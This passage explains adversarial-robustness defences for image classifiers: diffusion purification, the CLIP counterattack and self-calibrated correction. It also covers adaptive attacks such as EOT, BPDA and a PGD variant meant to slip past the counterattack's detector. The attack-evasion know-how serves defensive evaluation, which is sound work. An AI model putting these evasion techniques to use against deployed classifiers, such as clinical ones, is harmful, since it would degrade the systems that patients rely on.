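Purification also adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, but it usually does so once, in many steps, and without a vote. The noise drowns out the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model then rebuilds a natural-looking image. Purification gives no certificate, but it can be used against attacks that change every pixel by up to 4/255 or 8/255, far beyond the radii that smoothing can certify.

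The right amount of noise is hard to choose. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares three noise levels for DiffPure, the best-known purification method, on ImageNet. At the lowest, clean accuracy was 73.96% and robust accuracy at 4/255 was 40.63%. At the middle level, they were 72.85% and 48.24%. At the highest, they fell to 61.71% and 41.67% because the noise destroyed information the classifier needed along with the attack.

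Pei and colleagues explain this by splitting images into low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and brightness, and high frequencies, which carry edges and fine texture. Attacks damage the high frequencies more, whereas the added noise damages all frequencies. Their method therefore copies the low-frequency content of the incoming image back in at every step and lets the diffusion model rebuild the rest. On ImageNet, this gave 71.88% clean and 59.77% robust accuracy.

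For scans, this remedy preserves the wrong part of the image if the diagnosis depends on fine detail. It would keep the outline of the patient's chest but could replace a hairline fracture with texture learned from everyday photographs. Pei and colleagues tested only photographs. A clinic could check the risk without running an attack, by purifying scans with known small findings and asking a radiologist whether the findings are still there.

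### Correcting the image with the model itself

CLIP-type models offer a way to correct an image without a diffusion model. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that attacked images are "falsely stable". If one adds faint random noise to an ordinary image, its CLIP features move a certain distance, but the features of an attacked image move much less. Their defence uses this as an alarm:

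1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and measure how far the features move, relative to their length.
2. If they move by 20% or more, treat the image as unaltered and classify the noisy version. If the features have length 10, the limit is a movement of 2.
3. Otherwise, run two steps of PGD within 4/255 to push the features as far as possible from where they are, and classify the result.

The counterattack needs no training, and it needs no labels because it only has to move the image away from where the attacker put it. Over 16 datasets, with attacks of ten PGD steps at 1/255, it raised average robust accuracy from 2.70% to 39.17%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by ten points. In the same comparison, TeCoA, which makes CLIP robust by fine-tuning, had 26.54% robust and 40.25% clean accuracy. Random noise alone gave 3.86% robust accuracy, so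 most of the gain comes from the counterattack.

At 4/255, the defence reached 20.63% using five steps instead of two. Too few steps leave strong attacks in place and too many damage the image, so the user has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the attack is. The defence also works on models that have already had robust fine-tuning. It raised the robust accuracy of TeCoA by only 2.5 points, but that of FARE from 20.00% to 33.85%.

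Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, found that the counterattack often pushes the image from one wrong class into another. Their method therefore picks a class to steer the image towards. After a short counterattack, it makes several versions of the image, some mirrored and all with faint noise, and averages the model's answers. It then sharpens the average. For example, squaring probabilities of 60% and 40% and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 69% and 31%. Finally, it searches for a small change that moves the image towards the text features of this provisional answer and away from those of the closest competing class.

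On the same 16 datasets at 1/255, average robust accuracy was 51.68% and clean accuracy 60.21%. The method needs only a CLIP-type model, and Liu and colleagues report that it also improves the robustness of BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images. Robust accuracy was only 20.64% on EuroSAT's satellite images, which are also rare on the web. It was 69.99% on PatchCamelyon's lymph-node images, but this is weak evidence of robustness because it exceeds the clean accuracy of 54.41%.

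### Attackers who know the defence

True robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged. If a test shows the opposite, the attack was too weak. On PatchCamelyon, Xing, Zhao and Sebe's defence scored slightly higher under attack (52.85%) than without one (52.73%).

A likely explanation is that the attacks targeted plain CLIP and ignored the correction that follows. Xing, Zhao and Sebe say that in their main results the attacker knows the weights but not what the user does at prediction time. Such an attack uses the true label to push the image into the wrong class. If there are only two classes and the attack succeeds, reversing the prediction gives the right answer. Plain CLIP classified only 0.08% of the attacked tissue images correctly, so a defence that recognised attacked images and reversed CLIP's answer would score 99.92% on them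 without having learned anything about tumours.

An attacker who knows the defence can include it in the attack and look for a change to the image that still fools the model after the correction. For instance, the attacker could add a second goal to PGD, that the features should move by more than 20% under random noise. This would avoid triggering the counterattack, and the defence would leave the image unchanged. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that tailored attacks have broken earlier defences of this kind, and discuss how one might attack theirs.

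Gradient attacks often stall against defences that alter the input. Two common problems have standard remedies:

- **Randomness.** If the defence adds fresh noise each time, a gradient from one run may be useless for the next. The attacker averages the gradients over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- **Steps without a usable gradient.** A long chain of denoising steps may take too much memory to differentiate. The attacker runs the defence normally but replaces the difficult part with a simple approximation when computing the gradient. This is called BPDA.

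Pei and colleagues tested purification with attacks that take the defence into account. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all for the same classifier design. The PGD attack used 200 steps, averaged 20 random runs at each step and took its gradients from a simplified version of the denoising process.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | BPDA with EOT | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
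| DiffPure | 90.07% | 81.45% | 63.60% | 56.84% |
| Pei and colleagues | 92.19% | 89.07% | 77.35% | 59.39% |
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues) | 88.54% | not given | 63.38% | 65.93% |

DiffPure loses between 8.6 and 33.2 percentage points of accuracy depending on the attack, and the newer method loses between 3.1 and 32.8. A real attacker would use whichever attack works best, so the methods should be compared by the lowest accuracy in each row. By that measure, adversarial training does better than purification, at 63.38% against 59.39%, although Pei and colleagues present purification as the better method. They tested only 512 images because each one requires thousands of passes through the diffusion model, so the four-point gap is uncertain. They also acknowledge that nobody can yet compute the gradients both quickly and accurately, so a better attack might lower the purification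 figures further.

The distilled students avoid this problem because they are plain networks with nothing in front of them, so AutoAttack already targets the whole defence. Smoothing avoids it because its certificate holds however much the attacker knows.

A clinic that adds a correction step to a downloaded classifier should attack the two together, with expectation over transformation (EOT) if the correction is random, and also with the gradient-free Square Attack. These tests need a few hundred of the clinic's own labelled scans, even though the correction step needs none.
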